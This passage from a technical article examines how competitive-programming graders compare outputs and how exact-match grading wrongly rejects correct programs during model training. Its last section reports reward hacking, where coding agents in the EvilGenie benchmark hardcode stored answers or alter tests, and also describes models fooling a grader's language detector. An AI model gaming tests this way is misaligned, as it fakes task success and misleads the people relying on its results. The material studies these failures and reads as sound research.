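| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000.5 | 0.5, fails | 5 × 10⁻⁷, passes | Yes |
| 0.001 | 0.0010005 | 5 × 10⁻⁷, passes | 5 × 10⁻⁴, fails | Yes |
| 0 | 0.0000000001 | 10⁻¹⁰, passes | Undefined | Yes |
| 5,000 | 5,000.01 | 0.01, fails | 2 × 10⁻⁶, fails | No |

An absolute or relative tolerance alone would be too strict for some answers. Most programs store decimals as doubles, a 64-bit format with about 16 significant digits. Near 10¹², neighbouring doubles are about 0.0001 apart, so an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁶ would accept only the jury's exact double. A relative tolerance is too strict near zero. If the correct answer is 0 and a program outputs 10⁻¹⁷ because of rounding, any relative tolerance would reject it, since the allowed error is the tolerance multiplied by 0.

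The jury's number usually has some error, which uses up part of the tolerance. Suppose the true answer is 0.5, the jury's solution printed 0.5000004 and the tolerance is 0.000001. A program that prints 0.4999992 is within 0.0000008 of the true answer, but the checker rejects it because it differs from the jury's number by 0.0000012. A program that prints 0.5000013 is too far from the true answer, but it passes because it differs from the jury's number by only 0.0000009.

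If the jury's answer has absolute error e and the tolerance is ε, the checker always accepts outputs within ε − e of the true value, but it may accept or reject those between ε − e and ε + e away. Rounding the jury's answer to six decimals can use up half of a 10⁻⁶ tolerance, while rounding to twelve uses less than a millionth of it.

The checker's own arithmetic also involves rounding. On Codeforces, maroonrk describes a contest submission that printed 331997342.4970105 when the jury's answer was 331997010.5. The relative error was exactly 10⁻⁶, which the rules allowed, but testlib rejected the output. To allow for rounding, the library added 10⁻¹⁵ to the numbers it compared, which is far too small to change a double of that size. Mirzayanov's *testlib.h* now adds the 10⁻¹⁵ to the tolerance instead, so the allowance in the relative test grows with the answer.

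### NaN and infinity

A program that divides zero by zero may print NaN, which stands for "not a number". Under the usual rules of floating-point arithmetic, NaN is neither greater than, less than nor equal to any number. OI Wiki warns that a badly written checker can therefore accept it. Here is the faulty version:

```
if |p - j| > tolerance: WRONG ANSWER
OK
```

If p is NaN, then |p − j| is also NaN. The comparison is false, so the checker skips the first line and returns OK. Turning the test round fixes this:

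```
if |p - j| <= tolerance: OK
WRONG ANSWER
```

With the faulty version, a program that prints NaN on every test would get full reward on a problem with a single decimal answer. testlib's comparison function checks for NaN before doing any arithmetic, and accepts it only if the jury's number is also NaN.

A checker that accepts only when the error is at most the bound can still accept infinity. If the bound is ε × max(1, |p|), where p is the participant's number, an infinite p makes both the error and the bound infinite, and the checker accepts. The bound should always use the jury's number.

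testlib rejects an infinite output when the jury's number is finite, but it treats every number above 10³⁰⁰ as infinite and any two positive infinities as equal. If the jury's number is 10³⁰¹, an output of 10³⁰⁵ therefore passes. This probably explains a fault that BluoCaroot (2024), in *problem with testlib.h readDouble*, reported while preparing a problem. A checker with a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ accepted outputs too large for a double, even when their relative error was greater than that.

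OI Wiki's sample checkers for judges without testlib have two other weaknesses. They test `abs(pans - jans) < 1e-3`, and with some C++ compilers this `abs` is the integer version, which drops the fraction, so a difference of 0.9 becomes 0 and passes. Writing `std::abs` avoids this. Nearly all of these samples also fail to check whether a number was read, although OI Wiki advises setters to do so. If a program prints nothing, `pans` holds whatever was already in memory, which could be close to the jury's number.

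### Lists in any order

Sorting the output and the jury answer before comparing them gives a multiset comparison, which ignores order but counts repeats. A set comparison ignores repeats as well, which can hide mistakes. Suppose a problem asks for the prime factors of 12 in any order, with repeats, and the jury answer is `2 2 3`:

| Output | Exact match | Multiset comparison | Set comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
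| `3 2 2` | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| `2 3` | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| `2 3 3` | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |

Comparing unordered lists as sets is a mistake because sets ignore how many times each item appears. The mistake is easy to make in Python, where `set(output) == set(answer)` is shorter than code that counts the items. The comparison is wrong even when every item should appear only once. For the divisors of 6, it would accept `1 2 2 3 6`.

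A checker that sorts all the numbers before comparing them can accept a wrong answer when a number's position matters. Suppose the output must start with the number of divisors, so that the jury answer for 6 is `4` on the first line and `1 2 3 6` on the second. A program that prints `1` and then `4 2 3 6` is wrong on both lines, but sorting gives `1 2 3 4 6` for both outputs.

Edges and groups have the same problem. If the jury's edges are 1–2 and 3–4, sorting every number gives `1 2 3 4`, and so do the edges 1–3 and 2–4. The checker should first sort the two ends of each edge, turning `2 1` into `1 2`, and then sort the edges as pairs. If the edges are directed, it should skip the first step, because `2 1` and `1 2` are then different edges. For groups, it should sort the members within each group, and then sort the groups themselves unless they have labels such as "team A".

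A closed loop needs a different rule, because it can start at any point and run in either direction. The checker can rotate each loop to start at its smallest number, then read it in the direction that makes the second number smaller. `3 1 2 4` and `1 3 4 2` both become `1 2 4 3`.

These methods work only if every correct output is a rearrangement of the jury's. A network can have two minimum spanning trees with different edges, and sorting the edges won't make them match.

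When a checker allows a tolerance, it can safely sort a list of decimals before comparing, but sorting points with two coordinates can make it reject a correct output. Suppose the tolerance is 10⁻⁶, the jury's points are (1.0000000, 5) and (1.0000001, 2), and a program prints (1.0000001, 5) and (1.0000000, 2). Each printed point is within the tolerance of a jury point, but sorting by the first coordinate reverses the program's points, so the checker compares 5 with 2. It should instead look for a way to pair the points so that each pair is within the tolerance.

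### Spaces, letter case and extra output

Most judges accept extra whitespace, within limits. ICPC allows an extra space at the end of a line or an extra blank line between test cases, but counts a gigabyte of blanks as a wrong answer. The simplest way to allow for extra whitespace is to compare tokens, the pieces of text between spaces and line breaks. OI Wiki notes that a checker for a list of integers can then treat numbers printed on one line the same as numbers printed one per line.

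Ignoring line breaks is unsafe if they separate groups. Suppose the jury prints one group per line, `1 2` and then `3 4 5`. A wrong output of `1 2 3` and then `4 5` has the same tokens in the same order. The checker could compare the tokens line by line, or the setters could ask for each group's size before its members.

Ignoring letter case is reasonable for YES and NO, but a checker that did so would accept wrong outputs if a problem used `a` and `A` for different things, such as a key and a door in a maze.

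The notation of a decimal should not matter. NWERC accepts 17.000000, 0.17e2 and 17 as ways to print 17. A token comparison accepts only the form the jury stored, so decimals need a numerical comparison even when the answer is exact.

Most standard routines reject output with extra text, such as `Answer: 5` when the problem asks for only a number. Handwritten checkers often miss extra output. The example checker in Yandex Contest's *Checkers*, a manual page for problem setters, reads only the first line of each file, so it accepts anything after a correct first line and would miss any mistakes in the later lines of a longer answer.

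### Choosing a built-in checker

testlib comes with ready-made checkers for the common cases. Wang and colleagues list eight that they provided for CodeContests+, where a language model chooses among them for each problem with a single correct answer. Two of the eight, rcmp4 and rcmp9, differ from rcmp6 only in the tolerance. The other six are:

| Checker | What it compares | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
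| ncmp | Whole numbers of up to 64 bits, in order | Counts, sums, lists in a fixed order |
| hcmp | Two whole numbers of any size | A factorial |
| rcmp6 | Decimals in order, with an absolute or relative error of up to 10⁻⁶ | Lengths, probabilities |
| nyesno | One or more YES or NO answers, in any letter case | Yes-or-no questions |
| wcmp | Tokens in order, ignoring spacing | Words, or words mixed with whole numbers |
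| fcmp | The full text, including spaces and line breaks | Pictures made of characters |

The choice of checker depends on what may vary in a correct output. If only the spacing may vary, wcmp is a sensible default. It is too strict for decimals, and it rejects `yes` if the jury printed `YES`. fcmp is stricter still, because it can reject a correct output over one space at the end of a line.

A checker that is too lenient is harder to notice than one that is too strict, because no contestant complains when a wrong program passes. It is easy to use rcmp6 for whole numbers by mistake, since it can read them. If the jury's answer to a counting problem is 1,000,000,000, rcmp6 would accept 1,000,000,500 because the relative error is only 5 × 10⁻⁷, while ncmp would reject it.

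None of the eight checkers ignores order, and none suits an output that mixes words and decimals, such as `YES 0.333333`. wcmp would compare the decimal as text, and rcmp6 would stop at the word.

Checker names are not standard across judges. On Yandex Contest, fcmp compares two decimals instead of the full text. Yandex also has rncmp6, which tests only the absolute error. If the jury's number is 1,000,000 and the output is 1,000,000.5, rcmp6 accepts and rncmp6 rejects. The two agree for numbers between −1 and 1, such as probabilities, so someone who picked the wrong one might not notice from a few small tests.

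### An audit of rejected programs

One way to find an overly strict comparison is to read the outputs it rejects. Rua, Mersha and colleagues (2026) did this in *PerfArena*, which ranks 13 language models by the speed, memory use and energy consumption of their code. One of its two problem sets has ten programs from the Computer Language Benchmarks Game, a collection for comparing programming languages. The grader compared each program's output with that of a C++ reference. For each rejected program, the researchers reproduced the verdict and read the difference between the outputs to see whether the program or the comparison was wrong.

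The audit led to 21 fixes. Rua and colleagues give one total for two kinds of fix, those to the output comparison and those to code extraction, the step that copies a program out of a model's reply. They describe four steps in the revised comparison:

| Difference | What the comparison now does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing | Ignores repeated blanks, blanks at line ends, blank separator lines and a missing final line break | Any text output |
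| Letter case | Ignores it if the reference output does not depend on case | reverse-complement, which prints DNA sequences |
| Line order | Ignores it if each line is independent and carries its own label | binary-trees, where a parallel program may finish its lines in a different order |
| Last digits | Allows an absolute error of 10⁻⁶ | n-body, where adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding |

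While building the system, the researchers also found that the grader had rejected 15 solutions that differed from the reference only in formatting, letter case or line order. The benchmark does not specify any of these.

Reading rejected programs can't reveal false acceptances, so Rua and colleagues also reran all 735 accepted programs on full-size inputs. The grader had used small ones. The outputs of 733 programs matched the reference. Grok 4.6 wrote the other two for n-body, a simulation of planetary motion, and both started Jupiter in the wrong place. This changed the initial energy by 7 × 10⁻⁸, well within the tolerance of 10⁻⁶. After 15 million steps, the difference in energy had grown to 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, which was enough to fail. A tolerance of 10⁻⁸ would have caught the mistake on the small input.

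## How many correct programs does exact-match grading reject?

If the tests are sound, the number of correct programs that exact-match grading rejects depends on how many problems accept several outputs and how often correct programs' outputs differ from the jury's on those problems. But many tests are not sound, and it is easy to blame a missing checker for the rejections they cause.

### How common are problems that exact match can't grade?

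Quan and colleagues found the 30% share in only 100 Codeforces problems, so the true share could plausibly be from 22% to 40% (a 95% confidence interval). Wang and colleagues put the share on Codeforces at about a quarter, which is within that range, but they give no method.

In April 2026, Zheng and colleagues did a much larger count, using the language model Qwen3-235B to identify which of 34,757 Python problems needed a special judge. The problems came from a collection released by the company Prime Intellect. The model flagged 14.57% of them, about 5,060 problems. Of these, 78.26% accept several outputs and 21.74% need a tolerance for decimals. For a training experiment, the researchers kept the 26,000 problems that had a reference solution and at least five tests. A different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, flagged 2,800 of those.

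The easiest count to verify is a small one made by hand in *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), a study of models that look for bugs in contest programs. The study graded 39 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO), using custom checkers for six of them, and it lists what each checker verifies. One replays a printed sequence of swaps and checks the final string, and another tests a printed array against every query in the input. The other 33 problems have a single correct sequence of tokens. The six problems that needed checkers are 15% of the total, with a confidence interval from about 7% to 30%.

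| Problems | Who or what decided | Share that exact match can't grade |
|---|---|---:|
| 100 random Codeforces problems | Researchers | 30% |
| Codeforces as a whole | Researchers, method unknown | About 25% |
| 34,757 Prime Intellect problems | Qwen3-235B | 14.57% |
| 26,000 of the same problems | DeepSeek-V3.2 | About 11% |
| 39 USACO problems | Researchers, while writing checkers | 15% |

The gap between Codeforces and the Prime Intellect collection is too large to be sampling error. Much of it may come from the problems' sources. The Prime Intellect collection combines Codeforces problems with three older datasets, one of which also includes problems from AtCoder, Kattis and Codewars. Setters on different sites write different kinds of problems, and a site whose problems mostly require a single number as output will have few that need a checker.

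Different definitions don't explain the gap. Wang and colleagues count only problems with several solutions and treat decimals separately. By that definition, the Prime Intellect share would fall to 11.4%, even further below the Codeforces figures.

The language model's labels could be wrong in either direction. The prompt in Zheng and colleagues lists typical phrases to look for, such as "print any of them", so the model may miss a problem that accepts several answers without saying so. The prompt also tells the model to look for decimals and precision, which could lead it to flag a problem that asks for a number rounded to exactly two places, even though that problem has only one correct output. The count may also depend on the cutoff applied to the confidence score that the model returns for filtering. Zheng and colleagues give no error rate for the labels, so 14.57% is less precise than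 its two decimal places suggest.

### How often do correct solutions fail?

A direct way to measure false rejection is to run programs already known to be correct and count the failures. Zheng and colleagues did this with the ground-truth solutions in the Prime Intellect collection and report that 59.01% fail exact match, but they describe the solutions they counted in two ways. Their introduction refers to correct solutions for the problems that need a special judge, while a later section refers only to "the ground-truth solutions", which could mean the solutions to all 34,757 problems.

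The narrower reading, that 59.01% of the solutions to flagged problems failed, is much more plausible. If there is one solution per problem, the broader reading would mean about 20,500 failures. At most 5,060 of those could come from flagged problems, so more than 15,000 would have to come from problems that supposedly have one correct output. The narrower reading would mean about 3,000 failures, or 8.6% of the whole collection.

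A reference solution can fail its own problem's tests because a different program may have produced the stored outputs.

The figure is lower in the 26,000-problem subset, at about 43%. On 1,200 of the 2,800 flagged problems, the reference solution failed exact match but passed a checker written by a language model. This count excludes solutions that failed for reasons the new checker couldn't fix. Passing the checker is weak evidence that a reference solution is correct, because the system discards and rewrites any checker that rejects it. If a reference solution were wrong, this process would favour a checker that wrongly accepts it.

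An older audit, reported in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), found the same kind of failure in CodeContests. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues ran the solutions listed as correct in CodeContests on the dataset's own tests. Of the 122 test-set problems with Python 3 solutions, 35 had at least one such solution that failed.

That is 29% of problems. The share of correct programs that fail may differ, because a problem counts if even one of its listed solutions fails. The researchers also used the comparison function from AlphaCode, the system CodeContests was made for, so comparing the raw text might give a different number.

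### A dataset that rejected almost everyone

Wang and colleagues measured the rates for each problem separately. They sampled up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions per problem and kept the 10,166 CodeContests problems with at least ten of each. Because each submission ran on about 200 tests, the study required more than 300 million program runs.

On over 4,000 of these problems (about 39%), the old CodeContests tests rejected at least 90% of correct submissions (TPR ≤ 0.1) and at least 90% of incorrect ones (TNR ≥ 0.9). If the tests accepted every correct submission on the other problems, the average TPR would still be at most about 65%.

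These figures don't measure exact match alone. Wang and colleagues give two main causes, missing checkers and invalid test inputs, which made up about a third of the total. They don't report how many problems each cause affected. Brown and colleagues had already blamed the same two causes and traced the invalid inputs to how CodeContests generated extra tests. A program altered existing inputs at random, which could turn a positive number into a zero that the problem statement didn't allow.

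An invalid input makes correct programs produce different results even when every valid input has only one answer. For example, if a task-ordering test contains two contradictory rules, one correct program may print nothing, another may print both tasks, and a third may run until it exceeds the time limit. Exact match accepts any program whose output matches the jury's, while a proper checker would reject all three.

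Missing checkers probably can't account for all 4,000 problems. If 25% to 30% of the 10,166 problems have more than one valid answer, that is only about 2,500 to 3,000 problems. Even if exact match failed on all of these, about 1,000 or more of the failures would need another explanation.

*CodeHacker* provides some evidence of how the old tests perform after both repairs. The researchers selected 1,000 ordinary problems and 1,000 that need a special judge. They removed the invalid inputs from each dataset's tests and used improved checkers on the special-judge problems:

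| Tests | Problems | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Old CodeContests | Ordinary | 98.96% | 76.33% |
| Old CodeContests | Special judge | 84.73% | 77.69% |
| CodeContests+ | Ordinary | 96.02% | 85.72% |
| CodeContests+ | Special judge | 96.62% | 84.04% |

Without the invalid inputs, the old tests accept almost every correct submission to an ordinary problem. This suggests that invalid inputs caused most of the false rejections on ordinary problems. The comparison with the earlier study is rough, because *CodeHacker* used a different selection of problems and only C++ submissions.

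Even with checkers, the old tests reject about 15% of correct submissions to special-judge problems. The checkers are probably not the main reason, since the CodeContests+ tests reject only about 3% with the same checkers. Wrong jury answers are one possible explanation, since many checkers use the jury's answer to determine the best value or whether "NO" is correct.

### Why a high TNR can mean very little

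A grader with a TNR of 0.9 and a TPR of 0.1 accepts 10% of correct programs and 10% of incorrect ones, so its verdict gives no information about whether a program is correct. If the TPR drops to 0.05, an accepted program is more likely to be wrong than a rejected one.

TPR + TNR − 1 is the difference between a grader's acceptance rates for correct and incorrect programs. A perfect grader scores 1, while a grader that accepts programs at random or rejects all of them scores 0.

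Overall accuracy can hide how many correct programs a grader rejects, especially when most programs are wrong. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs for hard problems and 50 are correct. A grader with a TPR of 0.1 and a TNR of 0.9 accepts five correct programs and 95 incorrect ones. It gets 860 of the 1,000 verdicts right, so its accuracy is 86%, but only 5% of the programs it accepts are correct, the same share as before grading. A grader that rejected every program would be 95% accurate.

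Almost no programs pass when a problem is very hard or when its grader is broken. To tell which is the case, developers need more than the pass rate. They need some programs that they already know are correct.

False rejection can also hide weak tests. An incorrect program may be rejected because it breaks ties differently from the jury's solution or crashes on an invalid input, even though no test catches its actual bug. Fixing these grading faults removes the accidental rejections, so the true negative rate (TNR), the share of incorrect programs rejected, can fall even though the grading has improved.

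*CodeHacker* calls this a masking effect and found a small one in CodeContests+. Filtering the special-judge tests with a stricter validator lowered the TNR from 82.18% to 82.08%. The change was tiny because 99.66% of the CodeContests+ inputs in the study were already valid. The old CodeContests tests had far more invalid inputs, so masking may have been much stronger there. After the repairs, the old tests let through between 22% and 24% of incorrect submissions.

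Wang and colleagues therefore count a problem as usable only if both rates reach a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the largest version of CodeContests+ has almost twice as many usable problems as CodeContests. Even the smallest version has over 80% more, with a quarter as many tests as CodeContests.

### How rejections add up over many tests

Suppose a multi-answer problem has 20 tests, each with two valid outputs. A correct program is equally likely to print either one, and its choice on one test doesn't affect its choice on another. Its chance of matching the jury on every test is

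(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

or about one in a million. In general, if a program prints the jury answer on test i with probability qᵢ, and the tests are independent, its chance of passing all n tests is

q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

The table shows this chance when q is the same on every test:

| Number of tests | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 | q = 0.99 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 21% | 86% |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 12% | 82% |
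| 101 | Practically zero | 0.002% | 36% |

CodeContests has an average of 101 tests per problem. With that many, a correct program with a 99% chance of matching the jury's output on each test would fail more often than it passes. Extra tests help catch incorrect programs, but under exact match they also give a correct program more chances to print a different valid output and be rejected.

Using fewer tests doesn't necessarily stop exact-match grading from rejecting correct programs. When training its DeepCoder model, Together AI used 15 tests for each problem and gave a reward of 1 only if the program passed all of them. It chose the tests with the longest inputs because these were likely to be the hardest. But longer inputs often allow more valid outputs, so on a problem with multiple valid outputs, this choice may select the tests on which correct programs are least likely to produce the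 same output.

A program may also have to match more answers than there are tests. Many Codeforces problems put several small cases in one test input, and the program prints an answer for each. Exact match compares the whole output, so one different answer fails the test. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) reports that 439 of the 500 problems in its dataset put several cases in one input. The dataset leaves out problems that need a special judge, so the share may differ among problems with multiple valid outputs.

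The letter-copying problem from Quan and colleagues allows up to 500 cases in one test. The string "abc" has six equally good answers. If a program chose among them at random, its chance of matching the jury's answers on eight such cases in a single test would be 1 in 6⁸, or about one in 1.7 million.

### Why real programs do better

Real programs rarely choose at random among valid outputs. If they did, almost none of the reference solutions in the Prime Intellect collection would pass exact match on multi-answer problems with many tests. But if 59.01% is the failure rate for solutions to flagged problems, about 41% of those solutions passed.

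The main reason is that programmers tend to use the same few algorithms. Most programs for the task-ordering problem repeatedly pick a task whose predecessors are all done. When several tasks are available, the program may take the one that has waited longest (a queue), the one that became available last (a stack), or the one with the lowest number. Another common method, depth-first search, follows each chain of rules to its end, lists each task after everything that must follow it, and reverses the list.

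Take two inputs. Input A is the earlier example with four tasks, where 1 comes before 3, 2 comes before 3, and 2 comes before 4. Input B has three tasks and one rule, that 2 comes before 1. If each program considers tasks in numerical order and follows rules in the order given, these are the results:

| Method | Output for A | Output for B |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | `1 2 3 4` | `2 3 1` |
| Lowest number first | `1 2 3 4` | `2 1 3` |
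| Stack | `2 4 1 3` | `3 2 1` |
| Depth-first search | `2 4 1 3` | `3 2 1` |

Input A has five valid orders, but the four methods print only two of them. If the jury used a queue, a program that takes the lowest number first passes A and fails B. A program that uses a queue the same way the jury does passes both and will pass any further test. Its matches are not independent across tests, so multiplying the probabilities for each test greatly underestimates its chance of passing.

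A slightly better model divides correct programs into two groups. Suppose a share s of them always makes the same choices as the jury, while the rest match on each test with probability q. The expected TPR over n tests is then

TPR = s + (1 − s) × qⁿ

If s is 0.4 and q is 0.5, the TPR is almost exactly 40% on 20 tests, instead of one in a million, and it would still be about 40% on 100 tests. A moderate TPR on a multi-answer problem may therefore mean that exact match accepts one popular method and rejects the others. Running more correct programs that use the popular method would not reveal this.

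The choice of tests can also make correct programs more likely to print the same output. Some inputs to a multi-answer problem have only one valid output, so every correct program matches on them. CodeContests also includes an altered input only if 30 correct solutions printed the same output for it, according to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022). This filter would have removed many inputs for which correct programs often print different answers.

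Some programs do behave more like the random model. A program that shuffles its data, or stores it in a structure with no fixed order, may print different valid outputs each time it runs. Brown and colleagues saw this in two tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark in which models repair real software. Both tasks involve Python sets, which are unordered. The benchmark's own solutions sort the items, but some models' solutions did not, so the same code passed on some runs and failed on others.

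Repeated attempts can hide false rejections. Suppose all of a model's programs are correct, but only one in 1,000 matches the jury's output on every test. The model would almost certainly fail with a single attempt, but with the 10,000 attempts that Brown and colleagues allowed on CodeContests, it would almost certainly pass at least once. A benchmark that counts any success would then mark the problem as solved, even though the grader had rejected about 9,990 correct programs.

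## What do models do when their valid answers are rejected?

When a grader rejects a model's valid answers, the model's response depends partly on whether it can see the tests. In ordinary reinforcement learning it gets only a reward, so false rejections change which programs it learns to write. A coding agent, a model that can run commands and edit files, may instead find the stored answers and copy them.

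### One match in a group of eight

GRPO turns each reward into an advantage by comparing it with the other rewards in its group. Suppose a model writes eight programs for a problem with several valid answers. Four are correct, but only one of those prints the jury answer on every test. The reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing.

A sound checker accepts all four correct programs, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Exact match accepts one program, so the mean is 1/8 and the standard deviation is √(1/8 × 7/8), or about 0.33. These are the advantages, with a last column for a group in which no program matches:

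| Programs | Sound checker | Exact match, one match | Exact match, no match |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The correct program that may match | +1 | +2.65 | 0 |
| The other three correct programs | +1 | −0.38 | 0 |
| The four incorrect programs | −1 | −0.38 | 0 |

When only one of the four correct programs matches the expected output, exact match penalises the other three as much as the four incorrect ones. The advantages of the four correct programs still add up to about +1.5, compared with +4 under a sound checker. Training therefore still favours correct programs overall, but more weakly, and it reinforces only the one that matches.

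What a model learns from a program that matches the jury's output depends on why the program matched. If both the program and the jury's solution to the task-ordering problem use a queue, training makes the model use queues more often and stacks less often, although both are correct. If the program matched by luck, training makes its other details more common for no good reason.

The model learns nothing from a group in which no program matches the jury's output, and such groups can be common. Suppose each group has eight programs, half of the model's programs are correct, and a quarter of the correct ones match. Each program then has a 1 in 8 chance of acceptance, and 34% of groups have no accepted program. If only one correct program in 100 matches, 96% of groups have none. With a sound checker, all eight programs would get the same verdict less than 1% of the time.

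*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes the same two outcomes for agents that repair software, where hidden tests determine the reward. If the tests reject every reasonable repair, the model learns nothing and the computing time is wasted. If they reject only some, training favours repairs that happen to match details missing from the task description, such as the exact wording of an error message the agent has never seen.

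### Training with and without checkers

Zheng and colleagues measured the effect by training Qwen3-8B with GRPO, using either exact match or checkers that a language model had written. Each group had eight programs. One training set had all 26,000 Python problems, and the other had only the 1,200 whose reference solution failed exact match but passed the new checker. The researchers then tested each model on two versions of LiveCodeBench, with four attempts at every problem:

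| Training problems | Grader | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | None | 25.09% | 27.21% |
| 1,200 | Exact match | 27.24% | 27.94% |
| 1,200 | Checkers | 33.15% | 32.35% |
| 26,000 | Exact match | 37.19% | 34.12% |
| 26,000 | Checkers | 38.17% | 36.03% |

Training on the 1,200 problems with exact match improved the model by 2.2 points on v5 and 0.7 on v6, while training with checkers improved it by 8.1 and 5.1. But the researchers chose these problems because exact match rejects a solution believed to be correct, so the benefit of checkers should be unusually large.

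The full dataset is a better guide to ordinary training. The 1,200 problems make up less than 5% of it, and checkers raised the scores by only 1.0 point on v5 (11 more correct out of 1,116 attempts at 279 problems) and 1.9 points on v6 (13 more out of 680 attempts).

Zheng and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so differences this small could be due to chance. For comparison, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B four times with accurate grading in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, and the final scores on a set of basic Python problems had a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

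The gains from the smaller set are harder to attribute to chance. The model trained with checkers produced 66 more correct attempts on v5 and 30 more on v6, and it led throughout training. But the two benchmark versions cover overlapping months, so the v6 result is not fully independent of the v5 result.

The number of problems mattered more than the grader in this experiment. Training on 26,000 problems graded by exact match gave a better model than training on 1,200 graded by checkers.

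Wang and colleagues found fairly small gains with a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, which they first fine-tuned on examples of reasoning. They compared training on CodeContests with training on CodeContests+ and averaged 15 attempts at each LiveCodeBench problem:

| Difficulty | CodeContests | CodeContests+ | Gain in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy | 95.8% | 96.5% | 0.7 |
| Medium | 78.6% | 81.2% | 2.6 |
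| Hard | 32.9% | 34.0% | 1.1 |

We can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from checkers, because CodeContests+ also has new tests, and all its inputs pass its validators. For training, Wang and colleagues kept only problems on which the new tests had a TPR and a TNR of at least 0.9. That choice favoured the new tests, even if both runs used the same problems.

The gains may seem small, given that the dataset's old tests rejected at least 90% of correct submissions on over 4,000 problems. One likely reason is that when a problem's tests reject almost everything, most of its groups have equal rewards. Such groups waste computing time but don't push the model in a wrong direction.

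### Random errors and repeated errors

Much of the research on faulty graders assumes that their errors are random. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses training with such errors and shows that the outcome depends on the sign of TPR + TNR − 1, which is the acceptance rate for correct programs minus the rate for incorrect ones. Random errors mainly slow learning if this value is positive, but training makes the model worse if it is negative. In the paper's experiments on programming tasks with artificial errors, the boundary was also at zero.

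If exact match behaved like this, it would do little lasting harm as long as it accepted correct programs more often than incorrect ones. Plesner and colleagues provide some support for this optimistic view. They trained Qwen3-8B on 374 basic Python problems and, with a fixed probability, reversed the test results of an entire group:

| Share of groups reversed | Score late in training, compared with accurate grading |
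|---:|---|
| Up to 20% | Within 1 point |
| 30% | About 2 points lower |
| 40% or more | Much lower |

The estimates are uncertain. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Reversing a group turns every advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

At 20%, the average is 60% of the accurate value and still has the right sign. At 50%, it is zero.

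Exact match makes a different kind of error, because it can accept one correct program and reject another in the same group. Plesner and colleagues also reversed the results of individual programs. When they did this to 10% of programs, the best score during training was 86.4%, compared with 89.1% when they reversed 10% of whole groups and 90.0% with accurate grading. The 86.4% figure comes from only two runs.

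Exact match will also reject the same valid output every time the problem comes up, whereas Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sums of decimals to study repeated grading errors. In one experiment, the grader rejected every correct answer that contained a common mark for opening a formula. The models learned to leave the mark out and eventually did about as well as models trained with an accurate grader.

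Both models learned even from a grader that rejected every answer in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that caused the grader's language detector to misclassify its answers. In these experiments, repeatedly accepting wrong answers did more damage than repeatedly rejecting correct ones.

These models could satisfy the grader because the same habit worked for every problem. In a programming dataset, no single habit may work, since one jury solution may print the smallest valid order and another may print whatever order its queue produces. Learning the jury's choice for one problem may therefore not help a model with the next. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a grader rejects every answer in some subject, the model gets no useful signal in that subject.

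Studies of errors that occur in real data are less reassuring. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that a model's code training suffered when it included problems whose tests could not be verified or whose official solutions failed the tests. The researchers suggest that these problems led the model to discard correct algorithms. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that real human annotation errors lowered accuracy by 5% to 12% in models trained to turn questions into database queries.

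Neither study isolates the effect of rejecting valid alternatives, because an official solution can also fail when a test is wrong, and a wrong annotation can also reward wrong answers. *TinyV* (2025) comes closer because it studies maths answers that graders reject even though they are equivalent to the reference. These rejections often happen because the answer or the reference contains ordinary words. *TinyV* found that reducing them improved training.

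### Agents that can see the tests

If an agent can read the test files, it can also respond by writing a program that returns the stored answers, or by changing the tests so that its program passes. This is reward hacking, which means getting the reward without doing the intended task.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) is a benchmark for this behaviour built from 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems. The agent works in a folder with the problem statement, an empty solution file, a test script and most of the test cases with their expected outputs. The benchmark holds back 30% of the tests, up to ten, without the agent's knowledge.

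Gabor and colleagues call a problem ambiguous if the tests accept only one of several valid outputs or contradict the problem statement. They found nine such problems, seven by asking GPT-5 to look for them and two while reading the agents' work. The other 145 are unambiguous. The problems come from v5 and v6 of LiveCodeBench, which Zheng and colleagues used to compare their models, so Zheng and colleagues probably marked some correct programs as wrong too.

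Three coding agents from 2025 each attempted every problem once. The table shows how often they hardcoded answers, meaning that they wrote or loaded stored outputs instead of computing them:

| Agent | 145 unambiguous problems | Nine ambiguous problems |
|---|---:|---:|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 2 |

For some ambiguous problems, the stored answer follows a rule, such as taking the first valid output in alphabetical order. An agent could work out that rule from the tests and follow it in an honest program. For other problems, the stored answer is arbitrary.

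One of these is the AtCoder problem arc191_c. The program gets a number N and must print two positive integers, A and M, such that N is the smallest positive n for which Aⁿ − 1 is a multiple of M. For N = 3, the stored answer is `2 7`. The powers 2, 4 and 8 leave remainders of 2, 4 and 1 when divided by 7, so n = 3 is the smallest n that gives a remainder of 1. The pair `4 9` is also correct, because 4, 16 and 64 leave remainders of 4, 7 and 1 when divided by 9.

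The tests reject a simple general solution, A = N + 1 and M = N². For N = 1, any A works with M = 1, but the stored answer is `20250126 1`. The first number is the contest date, so no program could derive it from the input. An agent can pass this test only by hardcoding the answer or changing the test.

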